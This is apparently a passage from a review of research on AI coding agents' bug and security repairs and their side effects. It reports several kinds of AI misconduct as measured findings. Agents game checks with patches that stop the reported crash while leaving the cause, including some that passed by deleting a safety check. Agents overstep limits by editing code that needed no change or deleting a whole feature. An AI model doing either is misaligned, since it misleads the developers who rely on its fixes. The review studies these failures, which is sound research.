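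Claude Haiku 4.5 did well on SAT but badly on tasks where answers were harder to check. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it got 35% right at first, then changed 38% of those right answers to wrong ones, slightly more than it corrected. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues did not find this pattern in the other models, or in Haiku on other tasks.

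### When the complaint is real

One objection is that repair usually starts with a complaint. A user reports a crash because the program crashed, and the report often includes the input that caused it. If the model revises only programs that someone has complained about, the $q$ in the equation becomes the share of complaints that are false, instead of the share of all programs that work. With the invented rates from before, revision would do net harm only if more than 94% of complaints were false.

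Huang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 supports this view. When GPT-4 reviewed all its answers, the number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. When the researchers used the answer key to have it revise only the wrong ones, the number rose to 195. As Reitich points out, the second procedure couldn't make a correct answer wrong, because it left the correct answers unchanged.

The reply weakens the results of Wang-Lin and colleagues, Zhang and *MatSciBench*, at least as estimates of what happens after a bug report, because in those studies nobody had pointed out a flaw and the models had no evidence to work from. The results are still relevant when a model looks for flaws on its own, as an automatic code reviewer does.

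Even there, current models seem to invent far fewer faults than older ones. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models such as GPT-4o whether short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs, and usually did so more often when they also had to explain the fault and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked to explain and fix, the original models had rejected 60.7% of the programs labelled correct, and the newer ones rejected 20.3%. Many of the newer models' rejections were justified, because the programs had bugs that the benchmark's tests had missed. With corrected labels, the newer models wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs when they had to explain and fix, and 3.7% when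 they only had to give a verdict.

A low rate of false rejection can still produce many false complaints if most of the code is sound. Farrag supposes that 10 of 100 programs are buggy. The newer models would reject about 9.9 of those 10 but also 5.3 of the 90 correct ones, so about a third of their complaints would be false. Their fixes would repair about 9.2 of the buggy programs, since 93.1% of the fixes passed the tests. Even if every edit to a correct program broke it, which didn't happen, revision would fix more programs than it broke. Under that assumption, revision would do more harm than good only if more than about 94% of the programs were correct to begin with, a share far above any in the experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues. But these were short programs, mostly with a single planted bug, and larger programs would be harder to judge.

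Reports from people can also be out of date. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, cite an estimate that up to 49% of bug reports are duplicates. They gave agents 200 real bug reports with code that already had the developers' fix, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The five models, all from early 2026 or before, changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. These figures don't measure $\beta$ because they count unnecessary edits rather than broken programs.

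Evidence that the bug had gone helped only partly. The table gives the share of cases in which two of the models left the code alone:

| What the agent received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| The report, in a project with a test showing that the bug was fixed | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| An instruction to edit the code | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| An instruction to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
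| An instruction to reproduce the bug and change nothing if it was gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Sonnet recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs under the last two instructions, but it edited the code much less often under the last one. So it often made a change despite recognising that none was needed, apparently because it treated the task as requiring one.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tested permission to do nothing on programs with an incorrect fix, where the bug still needed work. Sonnet then edited the code in only 18.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 6.4%, less often than when they received the report alone. Like steering, the instruction reduced necessary edits as well as unnecessary ones.

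Another weakness of the reply is that a program with a real bug is still mostly right. In a SWE-bench task with one failing test and the median 51 passing ones, $q$ is 98% if we count tests instead of programs. An agent that fixes the failing test 80% of the time would, on average, break more tests than it fixed if it broke more than 1.6% of the others. This is a crude count, because one bad edit can break many tests at once and some tests matter more than others. But it means that even when a complaint is accurate, the rest of the program is safe only if the model limits its changes to the part that is wrong.

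Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, measured how many unneeded changes agents make when they fix real bugs. They took 6,728 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, removed one block of changed code at a time, and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches. By this measure, agents don't over-edit more than people do.

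The comparison depends on which blocks of code count as needed. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developers' fix, the developers were 4.5 points ahead. Of the agents' unneeded blocks that the researchers examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising or suppressing an error on similar inputs. The benchmark's tests passed with and without these blocks, so they can't show whether the changes did any harm.

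## Does ending the reported failure remove its cause?

If agents in repair loops focus on the complaint, many patches should stop the reported failure without removing its cause. If unchecked mistakes are the main problem, agents should correct the cause more often when they have better information about it. The explanation that new flaws come from revising sound work is about damage elsewhere in the program, so it implies little about whether the original flaw gets fixed.

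Security flaws are the best place to compare these predictions. The report is often a single *proof-of-concept input* that crashes the program, and the mistake that causes the crash may be in a distant part of the code. Developers can also easily stop a crash without understanding it, as some Linux developers did when they patched the line that crashed.

### A compiler mistake that crashed the virtual machine

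*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw, CVE-2022-1276, in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. mruby compiles a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. The compiler puts up to 14 arguments into separate slots, but packs 15 or more into an array and passes it in one slot. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine how to read them.

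The mistake was in how the compiler handled assignments with two extra arguments, a keyword argument and the value to assign. The compiler should have packed the arguments into an array once there were 13 ordinary ones, for a total of 15, but the check used 14. With 13 ordinary arguments, it therefore left all 15 unpacked. Because a count of 15 signals packed arguments, the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory out of bounds.

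The crash report pointed to the virtual machine. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while an AI agent added a check in the virtual machine that the value is an array. Both patches stop the reported crash.

| Assignment with 13 ordinary arguments | Before | Agent's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| To part of a string (the complaint) | invalid read | no crash | right |
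| To part of an array | invalid read | invalid read | right |
| To part of a string, when the first argument is an array | wrong result, no crash | wrong result, no crash | right |

The case in the second row remained exploitable because several routines in the virtual machine read arguments and the agent had protected only one of them. In the third row, the first argument passes the agent's check because it is an array. The virtual machine then unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list, and the program computes its answer from the wrong values without any warning. The agent didn't cause this error, since the result was also wrong before the patch, but finding and fixing the mistake in the compiler would have corrected it.

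### Choosing flaws with a distant cause

Both of these patches would pass a test that only reruns the original input. An earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, relies on that test for its 300 flaws in C and C++ programs, and OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed it for 97.3% of them. In 81% of cases, the agent's patch changed a function on the *crash stack*, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. For 92 of the flaws, the developers had made their fix outside the crash stack, but 64% of the agent's patches for these flaws changed a function on the stack and still passed.

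Shen and colleagues therefore built PatchBench from flaws whose cause is hard to find from the crash report. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects. They kept a flaw only if the developers' fix was outside the crash stack. They also compared the crash stack with the list of functions that were active when the program first reached the place that needed fixing, and kept the flaw only if at most half of all the functions in the two lists appeared in both.

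Agents might also repeat a published fix from memory. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' fixes. To prevent this, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code. At most 1.4% of patches then closely resembled the developers' fixes. The researchers also examined those fixes by hand, discarded the ones that missed the cause, and removed unrelated changes from the rest. This gave them a *reference fix* for each task.

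Each agent received the code, the crash report, the proof-of-concept input, and commands to build the program and rerun that input. The researchers told it to fix the root cause without breaking anything, then graded the patch with two checks it never saw.

The *security check* tests a patch on other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and the patch passes if none of them causes a memory error. To find these inputs, the researchers ran fuzzers, tools that generate many altered inputs, for 20 minutes per flaw. Fuzzing from the original input found a median of 33 new crashing inputs, and ordinary fuzzing found 4. The check samples $T$, the set of inputs that trigger the flaw, much more thoroughly than the complaint does.

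The *semantic check* runs the patched program on harmless inputs, which cause no memory error in either the flawed program or the version with the reference fix. The patched program must handle them without a memory error and produce the same output as the reference version. It must also pass every project test that the reference version passes.

### Stopped crashes and sound fixes

The three best agents stopped over 97% of the original crashes but solved only 57% to 59% of the tasks. The table also includes an older model, GPT-5, running in OpenHands, the same open-source agent software used with GPT-5.6 Sol.

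| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | Security check passed | Semantic check passed | Both passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

GPT-5 stopped almost as many crashes as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its solve rate was 16 points lower, so testing only the original input would miss most of the difference between the two models.

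Subtracting the last column from the two before it splits the best agent's results into four groups:

| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both checks | 126 | 59.2% |
| Passed only the security check | 48 | 22.5% |
| Passed only the semantic check | 25 | 11.7% |
| Passed neither | 14 | 6.6% |

The agent failed the security check on 39 tasks, including 6 where it hadn't stopped the original crash. So 33 of the 207 patches that stopped the original crash (16%) still let a related input crash the program. These fixes are incomplete even if the only requirement is that the program doesn't crash.

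The share of sound fixes is probably a little below 59%. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches by hand and found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed both checks still left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower the share to about 55%. But these flaws are unusually hard. In SEC-bench, fewer than a third of the developers' fixes were outside the crash stack, so agents should do better on an ordinary mix of flaws.

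### Old mistakes and new damage

The 48 patches that failed only the semantic check are harder to interpret. The check compares each patched program with the reference fix, so a patch can fail because it broke something or because it left an old mistake in place. In the third mruby case, for example, the input counts as harmless because it crashes neither version, but the agent's patch would fail on it because the program still behaves exactly as it did before.

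Comparing the patched program with the old version as well would separate the two kinds of failure:

| What the patch did on a harmless input | Compared with the old program | Compared with the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| Kept a right result | same | same |
| Corrected an old mistake | different | same |
| Left an old mistake in place | same | different |
| Broke a right result | different | different |

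*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) compares patches with the old program, as Gu and colleagues did, so its method also flags useful corrections. In OpenSC, a smart-card library, the developers' fix for a memory flaw also made a function stop and report certain errors it had previously ignored. The comparison flagged this intended change as a possible regression.

PatchBench's scores use only the comparison with the reference fix, so the 22.5% is not a rate of new damage. The results for each part of the check help narrow down how much of it is new. At most 4 of Codex's 213 patches caused a memory error on a harmless input, which would have to be new damage. Its patches failed a project test on 22 tasks and produced output that differed from the reference version on 42. Some tasks fall into more than one of these groups.

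For 18 patches, the only failure was output that differed from the reference. Wu and colleagues warn against treating every such difference as an error, but Shen and colleagues read all 18 patches and judged each a bad fix. In three, the agent had introduced a new flaw by adding a condition so broad that the program rejected valid inputs. In the other 15, it had changed code downstream of the cause. The paper does not separate old mistakes from new ones among those 15.

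Ending a reported failure and removing its cause can be hard to separate, even in a single patch. In assimp, a library for loading 3D models, a loop sometimes skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but changed the number of faces in the result.

The most common failure was a local guard, such as a bounds check or an early return near the crash. Among the patches that stopped the original crash but failed at least one of the checks, local guards accounted for 41 of 81 from Codex and 47 of 87 from Claude Code. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to different arrays later in the code. A few agents removed the feature instead. Buttercup, an agent from a security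 contest, stopped an overflow in the network tool nDPI by deleting all the code that extracted certain details of encrypted connections.

### Patches that pass the automatic checks

Buttercup was built for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which AI systems competed to find and patch flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the contest. Experts wrote the flaws for the final by hand, so agents couldn't have memorised the fixes. According to Shen and colleagues, *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta's system and Claude Code were wrong even though they passed every automatic check.

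The contest systems did worse on PatchBench than general-purpose agents with the same models. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, solved 48.4% of the tasks with up to four times the budget. One of its components can change only one function per patch, which may have helped weaker models but makes some fixes impossible. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a retest of 63 crashes from the final with ten combinations of agent and model. According to Shen and colleagues, the retest showed that general-purpose agents with the best models now patch those flaws well, and that the choice of model matters more than the software around it.

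When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test based on the crashing input that also specifies the right result. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used such tests to check AI patches for 209 flaws. They ran three AI repair tools five times on each flaw with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests developers had added.

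One of these flaws made the PHP function `range()` crash when a program called it with the number 9.9 and the text "0". PHP should treat the text as a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. An AI tool changed the right function, but it added a check that both values are text, so the call ended with an error message instead of returning the numbers. The developers corrected the condition that sent such mixed values to the code for text.

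Yu and colleagues sorted the 1,250 failures by hand:

| Reason for failing the developers' tests | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a different function from the developers | 515 | 41.2% |
| Changed the right function but broke the program's specification | 680 | 54.4% |
| Poor coding practice | 55 | 4.4% |

The 42.3% may somewhat overstate the rate of bad patches. Some of the new tests require a particular type of error or exact wording, so a sound patch could fail by reporting the problem differently. Passing the tests also didn't prove that a fix was sound. Among the 1,702 patches that passed, the researchers found 172 that got round a safety check, for example by deleting the check that had stopped the program.

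### 1Password's test of six flaws

The largest of these studies comes from 1Password, which sells security software and promotes its products on the same page as the results. The finding that AI patches need expert review also suits its business. But the company released all the patches and the software it used to judge them, so others can check its verdicts.

In 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for each of six recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux and Chrome. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, leaving 6,080.

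| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Complete fix with no other changes in behaviour | 26.0% |
| Complete fix, but with unwanted changes in behaviour | 20.1% |
| Flaw still open, no new flaw | 49.3% |
| New flaw added, whether or not the old one was fixed | 4.6% |

1Password's summary combines the last two rows as 53.9%. The 49.3% comes from *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (Underhill, 2026), and the 4.6% is the difference. Underhill also writes that 2.2% of patches opened a new exploit path. The shares add up to 100% only if the 2.2% excludes some of the patches that added a flaw, probably either those that fixed the old one or those that didn't.

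More than a third of the complete fixes were fragile, meaning they blocked the known route to dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, an attacker could send text to a component that would run it as a command. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text, whereas a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

Underhill quotes a 1Password researcher as saying that only about 17% of the patches in the top row corrected the root cause. 1Password's research page gives 17% as a share of all patches, which fits the other figures better. If 37.5% of the patches in the top row were fragile, the robust ones made up

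$$26.0\% \times (1 - 0.375) \approx 16\%$$

of the total.

These rates don't describe AI patches in general. 1Password chose flaws that needed changes in several places, and the success rate varied widely among the six flaws. Some of the prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. The company has also acknowledged criticism that its restrictions on cost and tools may have limited the models' performance.

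Comparing the prompts is more informative than averaging them. Underhill reports that the models fixed the flaw in 65.0% of attempts with accurate guidance, 50.4% with no guidance, and 15.2% with wrong guidance. They often followed wrong guidance even when the results of running the program contradicted it. 1Password's post gives 31% for accurate guidance and 15% for wrong guidance. The 31% counts only fixes without side effects, so if the 15% is Underhill's figure, the two percentages measure different things.

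### Wrong target, poor localisation or weak checks

Bad patches get through because checks are weak, but stricter checks alone would turn only some of the failures into sound fixes. When the cause is far from the crash, the larger problem seems to be that models fail to find it. A narrow target also makes patches worse, though the effect measured so far is modest.

PatchBench gives an upper limit on what stricter checking could achieve with the patches that agents already write. All 11 agents failed on the same 67 of the 213 tasks. Even perfect selection among all their patches would therefore have solved only 146 tasks, or 69%, compared with 59% for the best agent alone.

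Yu and colleagues' repeated repair attempts show a similar limit. For 34% of the flaws, some of the tools' patches passed the developers' new tests and others passed only the basic ones, so a stricter check could have picked out the better patches. For another 28%, every patch that passed the basic tests failed the new ones, so a stricter check could only have rejected them.

The evidence on guidance suggests that not knowing the cause is a large part of the problem. Accurate guidance raised the share of fixed flaws in 1Password's test by about 15 points, although the models still failed in a third of attempts. Better models also correct more causes when the check stays the same. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave three Claude models the same 112 bugs:

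| Model | Crash stopped | Developers' tests passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The paper's figures show a gain of 17 points on the developers' tests and 12 on stopping crashes, although its text describes progress on the tests as much slower. The models are getting better at more than stopping crashes, but a third of Opus 4.7's apparent fixes still failed.

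A patch can change the right part of the code and still fail, however. More than half of the failed patches in Yu and colleagues' sample changed the right function. Unlike PatchBench, that sample was not selected for flaws whose cause is far from the reported failure. PatchBench therefore makes localisation look more important than it would be in an ordinary set of flaws.

On PatchBench, raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's result only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Shen and colleagues conclude that money isn't what holds agents back. But Codex had reached the $5 limit on only 6.6% of tasks. On the others it had already stopped, probably in most cases because the original input no longer caused a crash. The result therefore can't show whether Codex was unable to find the cause or stopped looking for it.

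*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing what a patch had to stop, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and the same 101 known security flaws in both versions of the test. In the narrow version, one agent wrote a working attack and another patched the program until that attack failed. In the wider version, the first agent then attacked the patched program, and the patch also had to stop every new attack that worked. The researchers scored the final patches using human-written attacks that the agents never saw.

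The attacking agent got past a patch that had blocked its first attack in 41% of runs. For example, a patch that rejects one kind of file path may still accept another. The researchers didn't check automatically that each new attack was truly different from the earlier ones, so the 41% is an upper limit. The wider target led to more complete fixes:

| Unseen attacks | Blocked with the narrow target | Blocked with the wider target | Flaws with a better result | Flaws with a worse result |
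|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that the official fix stops (101 flaws) | 80.9% | 84.7% | 10 | 0 |
| Attacks that the official fix misses (40 flaws) | 47.1% | 62.5% | 7 | 0 |

This supports the view that loops target the complaint, because the same model could write a more complete fix once the complaint covered more of the flaw. But in the first row, broadening the complaint closed only about a fifth of the gap to full coverage. The attacking agent used the same fairly weak model as the patching agent and found no second attack in most runs, so the complaint often didn't get broader. A stronger attacker might have had a larger effect.

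It is less clear whether seeing a working attack makes a model write a narrower patch. It apparently did for one flaw in the study, where Haiku repaired only one route to the flaw when given a working attack, but a broader set of routes when given only a description. Across all 101 flaws, though, patches written with a working attack blocked slightly more of the unseen attacks than patches written from a description alone (80.9% against 78.1%), a difference that could be due to chance.

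Le and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 bug reports for 62 flaws in Go programs, either alone or with readable code that triggered the flaw. With the code, the model stopped the crash in 59 cases instead of 43, but it passed the developers' tests in only 30 instead of 26. The additional 16 flaws may have been harder to fix properly, since the model had failed on them without the code. Even so, the code helped the model much more with stopping the crash than with giving the program the behaviour its developers wanted.

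## How much working behaviour do AI repairs break?

A patch that removes the cause of a flaw can still break something else in the program. If this happens because agents don't check their work, they should break less when they know which tests a change puts at risk and run them before submitting. Cuadron and Gupta didn't try this, but Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) built a tool for it in *TDAD*.

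### A map of the tests at risk

The tool maps which functions in a project's source code call each other, which files import each other, and which tests run which code. It then writes a text file that lists the relevant tests for each source file. The agent fixes the bug, looks up the files it changed, runs the listed tests and repairs any failures.

The researchers tried the tool on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model that they ran in compressed form on consumer hardware. They compared a plain prompt, a prompt with instructions to write tests before the fix, and the same instructions with the map added. They ran the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests on every patch.

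| | Plain prompt | Tests first | Tests first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30%) | 25 (33%) | 25 (34%) |

Alonso and colleagues found that the map reduced the share of tests broken by 70%, and that instructions without the map increased it compared with no help. But about a third of the patches broke something whichever prompt the agent had.

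The two measures can differ this much because they count different things. If $n_i$ previously passing tests are run on patch $i$ and $b_i$ of them fail, then for $N$ patches

$$\text{rate per test} = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i n_i}, \qquad \text{rate per patch} = \frac{\text{number of patches with } b_i > 0}{N}.$$

Suppose there are ten patches with 100 tests each. If one patch breaks all 100 of its tests and the others break none, the rate per test and the rate per patch are both 10%. If every patch breaks one test, the rate per test is 1%, but the rate per patch is 100%.

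The rate per patch shows how often users can expect patches to break something. The rate per test also reflects how much they break, which is why Alonso and colleagues prefer it, but a single patch in a project with many tests can affect this rate more than dozens of others. The number of broken tests is also a poor measure of harm. A patch that fails every test has probably stopped the program from loading, which the developers would notice at once, but they could more easily miss a patch that fails only one.

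### Five tasks behind the result

The agent broke 407 fewer tests with the map than with the plain prompt, and two tasks account for 390 of those. Both tasks come from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. On one, the agent's patch failed all 322 tests with the plain prompt and 12 with the map. On the other, its patch failed all 80 tests with the plain prompt, but with the map it submitted no patch and so broke nothing. Outside these two tasks, the agent broke 160 of 8,843 tests (1.81%) with the plain prompt and 143 of 8,214 (1.74%) with the map.

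The harm from the instructions also comes mainly from a few tasks. On three Django tasks, the tests-first agent's patches failed all 603 tests. The plain agent failed four tests on one of these tasks and submitted nothing on the other two. With all five tasks excluded, the failure rates per test are 1.8% for the plain prompt, 1.6% for tests first and 1.7% with the map.

Those five failures matter when judging the risk of using such an agent, but they are too few to show that the prompts caused the difference, and the researchers ran no significance tests. On the task with 322 tests, the tests-first agent broke only four tests without a map, so the map wasn't necessary to avoid that failure.

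The agent with the map submitted nothing on 26 tasks, compared with 14 for the plain agent. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the map made it hold back when it detected a high risk, but the instructions are a likelier reason, because the tests-first agent had no map and still submitted nothing on 25.

The researchers also found that no patch both resolved its task and broke a passing test, and concluded that this model either fixes a problem cleanly or does damage. But the finding could be true by definition. They describe a task as resolved when its fail-to-pass tests pass, while SWE-bench's grader also requires previously passing tests to still pass. If they used the grader's result, any patch that broke a passing test would have counted as unresolved.

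In a later trial with another small model and 25 tasks, the agent broke no tests with or without the map. Showing agents the tests at risk may still be a good idea, but these experiments don't show that it reduces damage.

### Repairs in several places

A repair that needs changes in several places gives an agent more chances to break something. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four agents 404 bugs that needed such repairs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from Python. They counted the failing tests before and after each repair, and left patches that didn't compile out of the average.

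| Agent and model | Bugs repaired | Average change in failing tests | Repairs that left more tests failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.8% | −2.17 | 1.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.4% | −2.16 | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.1% | +2.10 | 11.3% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 27.0% | +1.50 | 10.4% |

On average, Claude Code and Codex reduced the number of failing tests, while Qwen Code and Gemini CLI increased it. But a single repair can distort these averages, as it can the rate per test in *TDAD*. Qwen Code's worst repair added 543 failing tests, about nine-tenths of its total increase. Without that repair, its average would be about +0.1. Gemini CLI's worst repair added 488, and without that repair its average would be about +0.8. The last column is more reliable because no single repair can change it much.

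The figures in that column are still minimums, because a patch that fixes three tests and breaks two counts as an improvement. For the stronger agents we can also work out a maximum, since a patch after which every test passes can't have broken any. Claude Code's patches passed every test for all but 29 bugs, so it broke a test in somewhere between 1.7% and 7.2% of its repairs. For Codex, the range is 2.5% to 12.6%.

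These agents had commands for running the project's tests and instructions to finish with no failures. The low rates for Claude Code and Codex therefore show that they can avoid breaking behaviour checked by tests they can run. The rates are weaker evidence about behaviour that no available test checks.

### Do stronger models break less?

In this experiment, the stronger agents did less damage because they failed less often. Every repair that made things worse was also a failed repair, so we can compare the agents on their failures alone:

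| Agent | Failed repairs | Of these, left more tests failing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 29 | 7 | 24% |
| Codex | 51 | about 10 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI | 230 | about 43 | 19% |
| Qwen Code | 295 | 41 | 14% |

When a repair failed, Claude Code and Codex were at least as likely as the weaker agents to leave the program worse off. Their samples are small, and the bugs they failed to fix were probably harder, so this doesn't mean they were more careless. But the results don't suggest they were better at limiting the damage.

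The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it, because each company's agent ran that company's own model. The two weaker agents used small, cheap models, so size, training and tools all differ. Two studies described earlier allow a closer comparison. In the same agent software, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5 on PatchBench's check with harmless inputs, although that check doesn't measure only new damage. In BOBA-Bench, which counts broken tests directly, the share of chains with a broken test was about half as high for Claude Opus 5.5 as for Opus 4.8.

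Newer models therefore seem to break less working behaviour, at least within one company's series. It is not known how much less they would break when they fail at equally difficult repairs.

### Information about the code

Nashid and colleagues also tested whether better information helps the weaker agents. They built Maple, a search tool for looking up classes, functions and pieces of code across a project. It helps an agent find what to change, whereas the map in *TDAD* shows what a change might break.

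On a sample of 82 bugs, Gemini CLI repaired 47 with Maple and 39 without it. But the average increase in failing tests was also larger with Maple, at 1.78 compared with 0.96. Qwen Code repaired 26 bugs with Maple and 24 without it, and its average increase in failing tests was 1.62 compared with 1.30. The researchers think knowing more of the code encourages an agent to attempt more ambitious repairs, which sometimes have side effects.

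That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Gemini CLI's higher average amounts to fewer than 60 extra failing tests over the whole sample, and one bad patch can break several hundred. The share of repairs that made things worse would be a better test, but the study doesn't give it for Maple.

The agents' action logs give some support to the view that unchecked work causes damage. Edits made up 26% of Gemini CLI's actions in successful repairs and 43% in failed ones, while test runs made up 23% and 17.5%. In failed repairs, it was also more than twice as likely to make three edits in a row without compiling or testing. But an agent stuck on a hard bug will probably edit more anyway, so the lack of testing may be a result of the difficulty rather than a cause of the failure. Claude Code's failed repairs had the opposite pattern, with fewer edits and more searching.

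### What the tests miss

All these counts depend on the tests available, and ordinary tests miss many changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues' generated tests found 260 patches that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Wu and colleagues point out that the developers' own tests had missed 215 of them. Some of the differences will be harmless, but a rate based only on existing tests is likely to be too low.

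Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, can notice problems that tests don't cover. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 AI patches for tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers can accept (*merge*) or send back. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

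The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches without being told who wrote them. They accepted 68% of these, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After the adjustment, about half of those patches would still not have been merged.

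The rejection rate doesn't measure how often patches broke other code, because the maintainers could also reject a patch for not solving the problem or for being badly written. According to METR, the change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly an improvement in code quality, so a falling rejection rate needn't mean that a model breaks less code.

The maintainers couldn't run tests, so they had to find breakage by reading the patch, and they probably missed some. But the agents had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to criticism as a human contributor normally would. METR does not claim that the models can't write acceptable patches.

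### Quality warnings in merged fixes

*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 merged AI fixes from Python projects. It used SonarQube, which looks for likely problems in code without running it, and compared the warnings before and after each fix.

The fix added at least one warning in 190 cases (15.7%). Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 were about code that is hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overcomplicated functions. Another 83 marked security-sensitive code for review, and 48 were probable bugs. The probable bugs came from at most 39 fixes (3.2% of the total), because 17 of the bugs were Claude Code's and only eight of its fixes had any warnings. Nearly half of the probable bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which usually make a Python program crash when it reaches the call.

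Cynthia and colleagues found that the differences between agents mostly disappeared once they adjusted for the size of the change. This suggests that the number of warnings an agent introduces depends largely on how much code it changes. A single fix produced 233 of Cursor's 331 warnings, so the average number of warnings per fix is as easy to distort as the average number of broken tests.

The study doesn't compare AI fixes with human ones. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) does, but its results depend heavily on the tool. It used two programs similar to SonarQube, CodeQL and CodeScene, to check successful patches from four models and the developers' reference fixes. CodeQL found that quality got worse in 5.3% to 14.8% of the models' patches, depending on the model, and in 50.5% of the developers' fixes. CodeScene found this in 15.8% to 26.3% of the models' patches and 19.6%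 of the developers' fixes. So the 15.7% for merged AI fixes can't be called high or low until someone runs SonarQube on human fixes from the same projects.

A correct patch can also make a program slower, and ordinary tests and quality warnings don't reliably detect this. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) describes an issue where three fixes differed in speed by more than a factor of two. The two slower ones brought back a large dependency that the developer had deliberately removed. When the researchers ranked models by the speed of their correct patches, the order was nearly the reverse of the ranking by number of issues resolved.

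### AI and human changes in the same projects

Three studies from 2026 compare AI and human changes within the same projects, which controls for many differences between projects. The studies cover all kinds of changes, including new features, so they are only indirect evidence about repairs.

The most careful of these studies, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), found more trouble with AI changes. The researchers looked for merged changes that needed a fix within 30 days by listing later fixes that edited at least one of the same files. For a sample of these pairs, two of the researchers judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one, and a language model then judged the rest. A researcher rechecked 60 of the pairs the model had accepted and found that 54 were right.

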